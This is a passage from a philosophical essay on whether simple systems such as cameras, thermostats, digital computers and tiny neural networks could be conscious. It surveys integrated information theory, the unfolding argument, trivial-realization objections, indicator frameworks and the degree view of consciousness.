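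Tononi defends his conclusion by pointing out that common sense once put the Earth at the centre of the universe. He thinks we should judge the theory by how well it explains established facts. For example, the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex has 16 billion, yet removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum consists of modules that have little effect on each other.

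Aaronson replies that the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that we never hear about. If Tononi rejects this because it is implausible, he is relying on the common sense that he told Aaronson to ignore. Tononi has a partial answer. People who have lost their cerebellum report that their experience is much the same as before, which is evidence that the cerebellum contributes little to *their* consciousness. The theory can explain this whether or not the cerebellum has experiences of its own. But this evidence concerns which neurons contribute to a person's experience, and we can learn very little from it about a grid of logic gates.

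Tononi also argues that even the experience of a blank wall has a rich structure. You are aware of many places at once, and of which are close together, above others or to their left. He thinks that something in the brain must have a matching structure, and that a grid of interacting elements does. Aaronson objects that smelling a rose does not mean that the rose can smell you. This isn't quite fair, since Tononi is talking about a grid in the viewer's brain, not the wall. Aaronson's better objection is that the experience of looking at a rope also has a structure, with some points between others, but a line of gates has almost no integrated information.

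Even if a grid of neurons explains why visual space feels the way it does, that grid is part of a brain that does much else, so the argument does not show that a grid would feel anything by itself. Aaronson writes in *Integrated Information Theory* that "the brain might be an expander, but not every expander is a brain". An expander is a network in which every sizeable group of parts has many connections to the rest. Aaronson accepts that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness but denies that it is sufficient.

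### A camera chip whose pixels interact

Tononi's camera chip has no integrated information only because its photodiodes do not interact. Suppose an engineer gives each pixel an XOR gate that combines the pixel's light reading with the latest outputs of its four neighbours. The million-pixel chip now has the same connections as the grid, and its Φ rises from 0 to 2,000 bits on Aaronson's simplified measure. Light on a pixel only flips its gate's output, so Φ is the same whether the camera is pointing at a face or has its lens covered.

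The pictures from this chip would look like random noise, so the camera would be useless. But if Tononi is right about grids, a large enough chip of this kind would be conscious.

Connections between pixels can also improve a picture. Suppose each of two neighbouring pixels subtracts half of the other's output from its own light reading, which exaggerates the contrast between them. If the readings are 0.9 and 0.6, the outputs settle at 0.8 and 0.2, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The pixels form a loop, since each one's output depends on the other's.

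An engineer could get the same result without a loop by sending both readings to a second layer, which calculates

first output = (4 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6)/3 = 0.8

second output = (4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.9)/3 = 0.2

Cameras with these two designs would take the same pictures once the pixels had settled. But the design with the second layer has a Φ of zero, and the one with the loop does not. You could not tell from the pictures which camera was supposed to be conscious.

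### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) base a general objection on this in *The Unfolding Argument*. For any network with loops, there is a loop-free network that behaves the same way, to any desired accuracy. Where the original uses a loop to remember earlier inputs, the replacement can pass them along a chain of units, one per time step. The replacement usually needs many more units, but a person who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell the two networks apart.

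Oizumi and colleagues had already built a small network with loops, which had a Φ of 0.76 in one of its states, and a larger network without loops that matched its behaviour for at least four time steps. They concluded that the network without loops was a "zombie", a system that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience.

Doerig and colleagues ask how anyone could find out whether this is true. Experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what people say and do, because we don't yet know which brain activity goes with consciousness. Both networks would give the same results in every such experiment. The theory's supporters must therefore either admit that the loop-free network might be conscious, which means giving up the theory, or insist that it is not, which no experiment can support. Hoel's argument about lookup tables is similar but applies to more theories.

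Doerig and colleagues also imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of someone's brain that processes sound with an implant that has no loops but sends the rest of the brain the same signals. The patient still says that the drizzle sounds like music. According to integrated information theory, the patient's experience of sound should have changed or disappeared, although the patient would never report any difference. One can also raise Φ without changing behaviour by adding something like Aaronson's polynomial system to a network and then undoing its effect on the output.

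Usher, Negro and colleagues reply in *When philosophical nuance matters* that this argument would also rule out theories that define consciousness by what the brain's internal processes do. Doerig and colleagues had tried to exempt these theories, pointing out, for example, that a loop-free network can still broadcast information to many processes, as global workspace theory requires. But a huge lookup table could produce the same behaviour without broadcasting anything. If identical behaviour makes it unscientific to distinguish a loop from a chain, it should also be unscientific to distinguish a workspace from a lookup table. The argument would then count against almost any theory about what goes on inside a conscious being.

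Usher and colleagues think researchers should use evidence from the brain and from people's own experience as well as from behaviour. They also recommend testing theories on humans before considering systems very different from us. Scientists often work this way. Physicists have good reasons for their claims about the centre of the Sun, even though nobody has taken a sample from it, because they have tested the same physics elsewhere.

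I think their reply shows that the theory can be scientific, but it gives less support to what the theory implies about cameras. In people, loops always occur together with the functions they help the brain perform. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains have loops because loops save space and energy, so a high Φ could accompany consciousness in humans without being what consciousness consists in. Even experiments that test the theory against global workspace theory use people whose brains are full of loops. A patient with a loop-free implant would be a better test, but the patient would report the same experiences whichever theory was true. The claim that only one of the two contrast-enhancing chips is conscious therefore rests mainly on the theory's assumptions about the unity of experience.

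### Digital computers

Most cameras send their chip's readings to a digital processor, and processors contain many loops. The theory applies to the physical circuits, not to the program, so the argument about one-way classifiers does not exclude a whole camera or a classifier that runs on a laptop.

Tononi and Koch concluded in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014) that digital computers would experience "next to nothing" even while faithfully simulating a human brain. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues described a detailed test of this idea on a very small scale in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025). They designed a simple computer with 117 units to simulate a network of four units. The computer needed eight updates to work out each of the network's steps, but it went through the same sequence of states.

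The four-unit network was integrated, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole had no integrated information and broke up into 24 small groups of units, none with a Φ above 6. These groups stayed much the same when Marshall and colleagues used the computer to simulate a different network. The computer's parts influence each other through a few narrow channels, and cutting the system at one of them loses very little. A larger computer of the same design would have the same weakness. Treating groups of components as single larger units did not make the computer match the original network either.

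Marshall and colleagues conclude that standard digital computers are not conscious, whatever programs they run. They leave open whether other machines could be conscious, such as quantum computers or neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons.

If they are right, a camera with a standard processor is not conscious as a whole, even if it recognises faces and follows them around a yard. Nor is a driverless van that runs on such processors, however many trackers it has. This is a much clearer reason for excluding them than Kuipers could give. But the 24 small groups each have a little integrated information, so the theory implies that even this simple computer contains 24 tiny subjects. It also implies that a large enough grid of idle XOR gates is more conscious than a digital computer simulating a human brain that is having a conversation. And a camera that is not conscious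 might become so if its maker ran the same face-tracking program on a neuromorphic chip, even if it still took the same pictures.

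## Whether a trivial example refutes a definition

Tononi and his colleagues accept that a photodiode with two connected elements is conscious, because their theory implies it. Others would take this as proof that the theory is wrong. To decide between them, we need to know why we think a simple machine is not conscious, which is surprisingly hard to explain.

### The small network argument

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue that examples of this kind are a problem for every current model of consciousness, because for each one you can design a tiny network of neurons that has the features the model requires but presumably has no experiences.

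If feedback were enough for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other would be conscious, because they form a loop. If synchrony were enough, three connected neurons would be conscious whenever they fired in step. If a loop between perception and action were enough, a thermostat would be conscious, and two neurons can model a thermostat, with one detecting the temperature and the other switching the heater.

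The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg proposed that all conscious states are resonant, meaning that a signal and the network's response to it sustain each other. Seven neurons can produce resonance. Three receive input and three compete. The winner suppresses its rivals and sends signals back to the input neurons that activated it, which stabilises the pattern of activity. The seventh neuron controls how closely the input must match before the network settles. This network doesn't refute Grossberg's proposal because, as Herzog and colleagues acknowledge, he did not claim that all resonant states are conscious.

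Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998 that consciousness depends on a group of neurons that has only loose connections to the rest of the brain and a large repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues meet this condition with nine neurons, in three groups of three, with weak connections between the groups. Each neuron can be in any of 2ᵖ states, which one can write as *p* binary digits. The three neurons in a group agree on a state one digit at a time, by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds and each later vote takes half as long as the one before, so the total is

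100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200(1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds

With ten digits, each group has 1,024 possible states and settles on one in just under 200 milliseconds. The example is a little unfair, because a neuron that can take part in ten timed votes does much of the work of a larger network. But real neurons can also fire at many different rates and in many patterns, so the number of states alone isn't a valid objection.

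Requiring attention as well adds very little, because a second group of neurons, perhaps only a few cells, can favour one competitor over the others by providing one extra input. Requiring cognition doesn't help much either, since a basic calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2.

These networks may be too small to be conscious, but two examples show that a large number of neurons is not enough. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours on the left and right. There is no obvious reason why this line should be more conscious than a line of three. A million neurons that all do the same thing at the same time are no better, because together they behave like one neuron. The number could still matter, since consciousness might require both many neurons and the right connections between them.

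Herzog and colleagues accept that loops and complexity may be necessary for consciousness. A neuron can hold a signal only briefly, but becoming conscious of something seems to take several hundred milliseconds, so the brain has to keep the signal going. (The unfolding argument, which Herzog later helped develop, implies that sustaining a signal does not strictly require loops.) They want theorists to use small networks as a benchmark and to specify which connections or how much complexity would be sufficient, and why.

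### Shevlin's three premises

Shevlin's version of the argument, in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, applies to any simple system, whether or not it is made of neurons. It has three premises:

1. According to some theory, any system that has a certain mechanism is conscious.
2. An engineer could build or design a simple system that has this mechanism.
3. That system is not conscious.

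It follows that the mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness and that the theory is false.

We can test the argument on global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting information. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes a network of five neurons that comes close to meeting the theory's conditions. Two sensory neurons respond to different inputs, such as a light and a sound. Both send signals to a third neuron, which controls what enters the workspace. A fourth processes the signal that gets in and broadcasts the result back to the sensory neurons and to a fifth neuron, which moves a robot's arm. With a few more neurons, the network might meet all the conditions.

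The three premises imply the conclusion, so a defender of global workspace theory has to reject one of them or accept that the theory is false as stated.

### Accepting that the network is conscious

One can reject the third premise and say that the five neurons are conscious. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) accepts this kind of result for its own theory. Under that theory, any network with the right organisation is conscious, however small, although its consciousness may be very limited in what it can represent or learn.

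Shevlin agrees that a good theory might have surprising implications, but he sees two problems. First, many people would think that a conscious robot had some moral status, even if a computer scientist had built it in a weekend. Second, if a theory of consciousness is supposed to organise our existing beliefs about which things are conscious, a theory that contradicts those beliefs does this badly.

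The moral problem is not evidence that the robot is unconscious. It may also be small, because an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant might give us no reason to treat the robot differently. The other problem is more serious, though scientists sometimes overturn common beliefs about what belongs to a category. Biologists who showed that whales are not fish could point to facts that anyone can check, such as that whales breathe air and suckle their young. But nobody can check whether five neurons, like us, have experiences.

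### Denying that the network qualifies

One can also reject the second premise by denying that the simple system has the mechanism. A higher-order theorist can claim, for example, that a camera's records of its own state are not thoughts. Shevlin points out that this reply is less convincing when a theory uses technical terms. The word "thought" is much older than higher-order theories, so it is reasonable to ask for an account of thinking before deciding whether a machine does it. But researchers introduced the term "global workspace" to help explain consciousness, so if five neurons fit their description, it is hard to deny that the neurons are a workspace.

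A defender can instead add a condition that the five neurons don't meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest asking whether the new condition is plausible, whether the science of consciousness supports it, and whether the system actually fails it. They consider three such conditions: being able to think, to act as an agent and to have a point of view. They doubt a very small network could meet these conditions, but believe an AI agent built around a language model could.

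They take their account of a point of view from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says a system has one if it systematically distinguishes changes it causes from changes that come from outside. When you turn your head, the image on your retina sweeps sideways, but the room doesn't seem to move. A camera that turns to follow people around a yard does something similar. When its motor turns it by two degrees, the whole picture shifts, and the software has to subtract this shift to detect what moved by itself. So this condition doesn't exclude the camera, though it might exclude the five neurons.

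### Limiting the theory to humans

A theorist can also accept Shevlin's conclusion but say that the theory was only about people. Global workspace theory then explains why you are conscious of one word and not of another hidden by a mask. It doesn't follow that everything with a workspace is conscious, because a workspace may have this effect only in combination with other things people have, just as turning a key starts a car only if the car has an engine.

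Shevlin thinks this makes the theory much less ambitious, since it no longer explains what consciousness is. It also makes the theory incomplete even for humans. If a workspace produces consciousness in people but not in simple robots, people must have something else that consciousness depends on.

Birch (2022) explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* why a theory restricted in this way is difficult to extend again. A healthy human brain with an intact network for global broadcasting is very probably sufficient for consciousness, because people can report what they experience. But no other animal has a human brain, and global workspace theory does not specify how far we can relax the requirement. A less demanding condition could apply to insects, but we would have less evidence that it is sufficient.

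Limiting the theory to humans is reasonable for a scientist who studies human brains. It does not help someone who wants a definition of consciousness that excludes video cameras, because a theory that applies only to humans has no implications for cameras.

### Why think that the camera is not conscious?

Most discussions of these examples take the third premise for granted. Herzog and colleagues write only that one "would not like to assign consciousness" to their networks.

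In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2017) investigates which beings deserve moral concern. He is unusually open about how heavily his conclusions draw on his own intuitions, and he describes several test cases so that readers can compare theirs. In one, a short program keeps increasing a variable called my_pain. He expects most readers to agree with him about some of the cases and disagree about others.

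Even if engineers can explain everything a camera does without mentioning experience, it doesn't follow that the camera has none. Neuroscientists may one day explain all your movements in terms of neurons, and you would still have experiences. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, discusses the more general worry that a complete physical explanation of a system seems to leave nothing for consciousness to do.

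Better evidence comes from our brains, which detect edges and regulate breathing without our experiencing either. A plain video camera does nothing more sophisticated, so it probably lacks whatever makes some brain processing conscious.

This gives us some reason to accept the third premise, but the argument also depends on how strong our evidence for the theory is. If a theory implies that the camera is conscious, the theory cannot be more probable than the claim that the camera is conscious. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the camera is not conscious can therefore give the theory a probability of at most 1 per cent. But someone whose evidence supports a probability of 30 per cent for the theory must also think it at least 30 per cent likely that the camera is conscious. The argument shows that these two assessments conflict, but not which one to change. Since no theory of consciousness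 is generally accepted, it usually makes sense to doubt the theory first.

The argument is stronger against a definition meant to capture what people mean by "conscious" than against a theory of what consciousness consists in. If people know that a camera has a stream of data and focuses on part of it, and still don't think this settles whether it is conscious, then that is not what they mean by the word, even if the camera does turn out to have experiences. A theory can better withstand such examples because people can be wrong about which things belong to a category. Many prospectors were sure that pyrite was gold, but their confidence was not evidence against the chemists' account of gold.

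### The hard criteria

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, include small networks in a checklist for theories. They ask whether a theory explains cases in which consciousness comes and goes, such as sleep and waking, or a masked picture that people see on only some trials. They also ask how experiments could support the theory if a loop-free network would behave the same way. The theory should then address small networks and specify which systems besides awake humans are conscious.

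A theory of consciousness should have to explain several different cases, because otherwise it could be about something much narrower. When each eye sees a different picture, people usually experience the two pictures alternately, which psychologists call binocular rivalry. Researchers have modelled this with six neurons, but Doerig and colleagues point out that the result is a model of rivalry rather than of consciousness.

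They applied the checklist to 13 theories. The table gives the main difficulty they found for each group, although some theories have more than one.

| Theories | What they tie consciousness to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Darwinism, orchestrated objective reduction | Neurons that combine features by firing together, or quantum processes | They don't explain cases in which consciousness comes and goes |
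| Integrated information, Lamme's recurrent processing | The right causal structure | A loop-free network could behave identically |
| Global workspace, higher-order thought, predictive processing, adaptive resonance | Certain computations | Small networks can perform them |
| Thalamocortical loops, NMDA synapses | Particular brain circuits, or a type of connection between neurons | It is unclear which other systems qualify |
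| Attention schema, sensorimotor theory, Self Comes to Mind | Complex mental abilities, described loosely | It is unclear which other systems qualify |

Making a theory more precise often replaces one difficulty with another. If a higher-order thought is any second stage of processing that represents the first, a very small network can have one. If it is a thought in the everyday sense, small networks are excluded, but we don't know which animals and machines have such thoughts. Doerig and colleagues suspect that vague descriptions hide the problem of small networks without solving it.

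Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that scientists prefer simple theories, and simple theories often have simple instances. Newton's law of gravity applies to two pebbles as well as to the Earth and the Moon, and nobody thinks this counts against the law. But physicists have measured the gravitational pull between metal balls in a laboratory, whereas we have no comparable way to measure whether a small network is conscious.

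According to *Comparing theories of consciousness*, researchers who responded to the checklist generally agreed that there were too many theories, but disagreed with the criteria. Some objected that the criteria assume a functionalist approach, which focuses on what a system does.

Michel and Lau defend higher-order theories in *Higher-order theories do just fine*. They say Rosenthal's version requires concepts, which they doubt a small network has. In the version they focus on, perceptual reality monitoring, the brain has to distinguish between activity that comes from the senses and activity it generates itself, as when you imagine a face. It also has to distinguish meaningful signals from noise and, most importantly, send the results to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions.

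The first two tasks don't exclude simple machines. Many professional video cameras can produce a test pattern of coloured bars, and a single stored digit can record whether the current picture comes from the lens or the pattern generator. Noise reduction is also a standard camera feature. So the requirement for general reasoning is nearly the only thing that excludes a camera. This requirement is not arbitrary, because Michel and Lau think the monitor's purpose is to help an agent decide what to believe. But they still need to explain why sending the monitor's results to a reasoning system should make the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing.

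Michel and Lau accept that a machine with all these abilities could in principle be conscious. They add that it might have to be so much like a brain that it would essentially be biological. They think the computation is so demanding that few kinds of hardware could perform it in real time. They also ask whether Doerig and colleagues are too lenient with some other theories, since a fairly simple network could probably also have an attention schema.

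### When adding a requirement is reasonable

Albantakis, who helped develop integrated information theory, thinks it is unscientific to add a requirement merely to avoid an uncomfortable result. Her examples include a minimum size, a complexity threshold and a restriction to living tissue. Such requirements are arbitrary if they don't help explain anything else.

She argues that any complete theory must state necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness. Some simplest system will then meet them, and we should accept that it is conscious, however odd that seems. She thinks such systems make us uncomfortable because consciousness and intelligence usually go together in animals, so we expect the same everywhere.

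Her warning about arbitrary requirements is sound. It would apply to the word "non-trivial" in Kuipers's definition if its only purpose were to exclude simple machines. It doesn't apply to the narrative clause, which Kuipers added to exclude mental processes that never become conscious.

But the simplest conscious system need not be *very* simple. The simplest known bacteria still have hundreds of genes and a membrane that they build themselves. They are this complex because a cell needs many parts working together to feed, repair itself and reproduce, not because biologists set a threshold to exclude fire. Consciousness could also need many parts working together, in which case the simplest system that a correct theory counts as conscious would be far more complicated than a camera. Albantakis gives no reason to rule this out, although no one has yet shown which parts consciousness would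 need.

She also accepts that we can test a theory of consciousness only on beings who can report their experience, which in practice means humans. A theory that does very well on such tests would give us some indirect reason to believe what it implies about tiny networks.

### Requiring many features at once

In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig criticize current theories for resting too much of their explanation on a few factors. Perhaps no single factor is enough, and we should look at many together.

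Shevlin suggests something similar to get around his own argument. We already use rough standards, such as general intelligence, to decide which things are plausibly conscious. People and many animals meet these standards, and simple robots don't. He proposes making the standards more precise and applying them to a whole system instead of looking for one mechanism inside it.

This proposal would exclude the camera, but it would give us no new reason to think the camera isn't conscious. Shevlin acknowledges that it would use the same factors that separate trivial systems from others. It also doesn't yet explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states within one person, because the person's general intelligence stays the same when a mask hides a picture.

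*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Shevlin, 2026) offers a more detailed framework, with 37 indicators at five levels: a system's behaviour, its computations, the causal structure of its physical parts, how it maintains itself as an organism, and how it interacts with its surroundings. The indicators include a model of the world, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and regulation of one's own internal state.

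Chandaria and colleagues charitably credit a thermostat with two of the 37 indicators, for adjusting its response to the situation and for keeping something steady. The framework gives it a 0.000 probability of being conscious, to three decimal places. A healthy adult human has all 37 and gets 1.000. A fly gets 0.913 with a set of indicators they made up for illustration.

A simplified calculation shows how the thermostat's probability gets so low. Suppose that each indicator is present in 80 per cent of conscious systems and 20 per cent of unconscious ones. (In the framework itself, these rates differ between indicators.) If an indicator is present, the odds that the system is conscious increase by a factor of 80/20, or 4. If it is absent, they fall to a quarter. The thermostat has one of the six indicators at the level of the organism, so if we start with even odds, they become

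1 × 4 × (¼)⁵ = 1/256

This is a probability of about 0.4 per cent, and the evidence from the other levels reduces it further.

The multiplication assumes that each indicator at a level provides separate evidence, once we know whether the system is conscious at that level. This exaggerates how much we learn from a simple machine. If a machine has no model of itself, we would already expect it not to monitor its own thinking. The list also includes the same seven features twice, once as computations and once as physical structure.

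To say that 20 per cent of unconscious systems have an indicator, we must already have decided which systems are unconscious. Chandaria and colleagues adapted their figures from labels in an earlier model and call this a useful first approximation. They describe the thermostat's result as a "face validity" check, a test of whether a method gives a sensible answer in an obvious case. If the framework had given the thermostat a probability of 0.4, it would have failed this check. Since they use the thermostat's lack of consciousness to judge the framework, the framework can't also be independent evidence that the thermostat isn't conscious.

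They also conclude that the thermostat counts as unconscious however much weight one gives to each level. This doesn't fit integrated information theory very well, although they include that theory at the level of physical structure. Tononi's theory implies that his two-element photodiode is conscious, even though it lacks most of the features listed there, such as a model of itself.

Indicator lists also have trivial realisations. Muehlhauser sketches a program that plays a puzzle game and arguably shows several commonly accepted indicators of consciousness. A robot vacuum would do quite well on a generous reading of the list of 37. It maps its surroundings, returns to its dock before its battery runs out, and changes course when something more urgent comes up. Stricter readings could exclude it, but they would need a defence. "Valenced affect", for example, might mean only that a system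 treats some states as good and others as bad, which McDermott's robot does. If it means that the system *feels* good or bad, we can't use it to find out whether the system feels anything.

The list is still useful. Chandaria and colleagues present the indicators as evidence, not as a definition, and such evidence can help with animals that resemble us in many ways. They warn that if we develop a test on systems we already consider conscious, we can trust it only for systems within that range. A fly is much closer to that range than a thermostat.

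### Parts of brains and groups of people

If a network of ten neurons can be conscious, your brain may contain billions of conscious networks. Doerig and colleagues call this the large network argument. The argument also applies to global workspace theory, because many parts of the brain, and arguably the immune system, have small workspaces. Philosophers sometimes call this the nesting problem, because the smaller candidates for consciousness are inside a larger one.

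Suppose two separate networks of three neurons are each slightly conscious. Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if we connected them. They might merge into one consciousness, remain two, or form new combinations. A theory that counts every small loop as conscious has to explain why you seem to have only one stream of experience.

*Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* accepts that each complete copy of the right organisation inside a larger network is separately conscious. It adds that there is no clear evidence of several copies in one brain, except perhaps in split-brain patients. Where groups overlap, integrated information theory instead counts only the one with the highest Φ as conscious. Doerig and colleagues object that this rule might leave only the universe conscious, because they assume a whole has at least as much Φ as any of its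 parts. That assumption isn't generally true in the theory, as the example of two networks joined by a single wire shows. Albantakis points out that global workspace theory has no rule for choosing between overlapping workspaces.

The problem also arises for things larger than a person. A company's departments might work in parallel and send competing proposals to a weekly meeting. The people there have time for only one or two, so they pick those that seem most urgent or best suited to the company's plans, work out what to do, and send everyone a summary. This is close to the structure global workspace theory requires. Hardly anyone believes that such a company has experiences of its own, beyond those of its employees, although Schwitzgebel has argued that the United States might be conscious if materialism is true.

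A company is a complex system, so raising the required level of complexity won't exclude it. Shevlin's whole-system proposal may not exclude it either. A company can solve problems in many areas, learn from its mistakes and answer questions about its own plans. If we judge it by its abilities as a whole, it seems more intelligent than most animals.

One could add a rule that nothing conscious can contain, or be part of, anything else conscious. The company would then be unconscious because its employees are conscious. But this rule has a strange consequence. Suppose a company is conscious and unconscious machines do all its jobs. If one person replaced a machine, the company would stop being conscious, even if the person did exactly the same work.

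Nesting also weakens our best evidence that the camera is not conscious. Experiments can show only that *you* don't experience your brain's edge detection, because you give the report. If a part of your visual system had its own experience, you could not know or report it. There is no positive evidence that any part does, and most people find the idea far-fetched. But to rule it out, we would already need to know that this kind of processing is not enough for consciousness, which is what we were trying to show about the camera.

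## More and less conscious

Someone who can't rule out that a camera has experiences may still find it absurd to put it on a par with a person. The degree view avoids this by allowing one thing to be more conscious than another. A person might be highly conscious, a bee much less so, and a camera hardly at all. The camera might also have no consciousness, since a scale can include zero.

A degree of consciousness is different from a probability of being conscious. If a thermostat has a 0.4 per cent chance of being conscious, it doesn't follow that it is 0.4 per cent as conscious as we are.

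### Richness, wakefulness and amount

Experiences vary in richness. You see, hear and smell more in a crowded market than in a dark bedroom. In his essay for IAI, the philosopher William Lycan says that an animal has a higher degree of perceptual consciousness if it perceives more information per second, makes more distinctions or has a greater variety of senses. By the first measure, a high-definition camera would do very well, if it perceives anything. But these are measures only of perceptual consciousness. According to Conscious Entities' *Degrees of consciousness* (2019), Lycan distinguishes this from awareness of one's own mental states and from phenomenal consciousness, and thinks that only the last does not come in degrees.

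People can also be more or less awake. Doctors often speak of "levels of consciousness" when they compare coma, the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state. *Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* argues that speaking of levels creates an illusion. An observer sees a patient become more alert and infers that the patient's consciousness has increased. From the patient's point of view, they are either aware of something or not, and only the amount of content varies. The argument relies on introspection, which is a weak guide to what someone in a confused or sedated state experiences. But dreams do show that someone can have experiences without being awake. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* reports that researchers have also been unable to tie these levels to a single brain mechanism.

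Neither of these facts implies that one thing can be *more conscious* than another. The philosopher Andrew Y. Lee makes this point with trees, which differ in height, age and number of leaves, although no tree is more of a tree than another.

### The light and the room

People sometimes describe being conscious as having "the lights on inside". In *The Light & the Room*, Lee uses this metaphor to separate two meanings of "consciousness". The light stands for what he calls subjectivity, which is whatever makes a being feel some way at all. The illuminated room stands for phenomenal character, which is the particular way it feels to be that being. A being has one if and only if it has the other, but two beings with exactly the same subjectivity can differ in phenomenal character.

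Lee thinks that talk of degrees of consciousness makes most sense if it refers to the brightness of the light. The size of the room is not a suitable measure, because a large room can be completely dark. If size measured consciousness, something with no experience could be highly conscious.

In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen, who had led the study of the woman imagining tennis, gave reasons to doubt that the idea of levels of consciousness is coherent. They pointed out that a sighted person may be conscious of more things than a blind person without being more conscious. They also argued that states such as dreaming and sedation differ in several ways at once, so one scale can't rank them all.

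Lee can accept the point about blindness, since it concerns the contents of the room. He rejects the inference that consciousness can't come in degrees because it has several dimensions. Size, health and athleticism also have several dimensions, yet some things are larger, healthier or more athletic than others. Suppose the inner light varies in intensity and in the width of its beam, and that the total light is the product of the two. A creature with an intensity of 0.8 and a width of 0.3 would then have a total of 0.24, the same as a creature with an intensity of 0.4 and a width of 0.6. If there is no correct way to combine the dimensions, we can't rank these two creatures. But a third creature with an intensity of 0.2 and a width of 0.1 is lower on both dimensions, so it has less light than either of them.

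This reply shows only that degrees of consciousness are possible, and Lee doesn't claim that it shows more. He holds that one being is more conscious than another if it has more of whatever consciousness is, so we can't be sure that consciousness comes in degrees until we know what it is. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2022) he nevertheless argues that most theories imply that it does. Integrated information theory does so explicitly, because it identifies the amount of consciousness with Φ. Whether global workspace theory does depends on whether one system can be more of a workspace than another, perhaps because it broadcasts to more processes.

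### "Conscious", "wet" and "bent"

Linguists call an adjective gradable if it combines with words like "more" and "slightly" and refers to a property that things have to different degrees. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue that "conscious", in the phenomenal sense, sometimes works as a gradable adjective with a minimal standard. Some philosophers disagree and think that "more conscious" is a misuse of the word.

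Gradable adjectives differ in how much of the property a thing needs. A linguistics handout from Stanford puts "tall" and "expensive" on scales with no lowest point, and "wet", "bent" and "awake" on scales that have one. Roughly,

*x* is tall if height(*x*) ≥ *s*

*x* is wet if moisture(*x*) > 0

The standard *s* depends on the context, since a tall child is shorter than a tall basketball player. "Wet" needs no standard, because any amount of moisture above zero is enough, though in practice we ignore tiny amounts. The difference affects comparisons too. A girl can be taller than her brother without being tall, but a wire that is more bent than another must be bent.

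If "conscious" works like "wet", anything with the slightest amount of consciousness is conscious, so even calling a camera "only very slightly conscious" implies that it is conscious. But a person can be more conscious than a camera without the camera being conscious at all, just as a soaked towel has more moisture in it than a bone-dry one, which isn't wet.

Lee and Mankowitz consider the objection that degree words fit badly with the phrase "what it's like". For example, you can't say that there is "very something it is like" to be a dog. But this may be due more to the grammar of the phrase than to the nature of dogs' experience. You also can't say that there is "very money" in a bank account, even though accounts contain different amounts.

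Grammar can't settle whether consciousness itself comes in degrees. People call a woman in her ninth month "very pregnant", although she is not more pregnant than a woman in her third, only further along. The argument does show that the question makes sense, so one cannot dismiss the degree view as a confusion about words.

### Where is zero?

A theory on which consciousness comes in degrees can exclude the camera only if it explains what it is to have no consciousness. A ranking doesn't explain this. Suppose a theory assigns 10,000 units to a person, 1,200 to a fly and 40 to a camera that follows people around a yard. A rival theory ranks them in the same order but subtracts 1,000 from each number and counts anything below zero as zero, which gives the person 9,000, the fly 200 and the camera none.

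In both theories, the person is 8,800 units above the fly. The theories differ on how many times more conscious the person is, but nobody can check that. So even if we could find out the order of all animals from flies upwards, and the distances between them, we still wouldn't know whether the camera was at zero.

The history of temperature illustrates the same problem. People could rank things by warmth, and measure the differences with a thermometer, long before they knew how cold things could get. Zero degrees Celsius is just the point where water freezes. Physicists located absolute zero once they had a theory of heat, and they found that nothing quite reaches it. Consciousness could likewise come in degrees whether everything has at least a little of it or most things have none.

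### Tomasik's tables

Tomasik, whose example of the tack had no exact step at which the pain became conscious, also sets no lower limit on the scale. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, he compares consciousness with being a table. A flat rock on a beach is not a table, but if you have a picnic on it, it does much of what a table does. We can imagine each object as a point in a space, positioned by its features so that similar objects are close together. Tables then form a cluster, and so do conscious minds. Since no object is infinitely far from the centre of either cluster, Tomasik thinks it plausible to see everything as resembling consciousness at least a tiny bit. Even an atom has a tiny degree of "tableness", because atoms and tables both have mass and can be stacked.

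But whether the degree ever reaches zero depends on how we convert distance into similarity. If similarity is e⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the distance from the centre, an object at a distance of 10 has a similarity of about 0.00005, and no distance gives exactly zero. If similarity is 1 − *d*/10, with zero for everything further away than 10, most objects have none. Nothing about tables or minds gives us a reason to use the first formula. Tomasik allows definite boundaries, as long as we admit that they are arbitrary. So on his account, we may choose to recognise a tiny degree of consciousness in the camera, but we have not discovered it.

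The strongest reply is that resembling a thing is different from having some of it. Pyrite resembles gold more closely than chalk does, but it doesn't contain more gold. Similarly, a camera could share many features with a brain and still have no experience.

Tomasik would answer that gold atoms share a physical constitution, but conscious minds share no inner property for the word to refer to. He thinks that if you define consciousness by pointing to your present feeling, you must either exclude every mind that differs slightly from yours or choose a measure of similarity. Schwitzgebel's definition by example assumes the opposite, that one obvious feature unites the positive examples. If Schwitzgebel is right, whether the camera has that feature is a further question that no measure of overall resemblance can answer. On Tomasik's view, once we know how the camera works, we only have to decide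 how much to care about it.

### From physical theories to panpsychism

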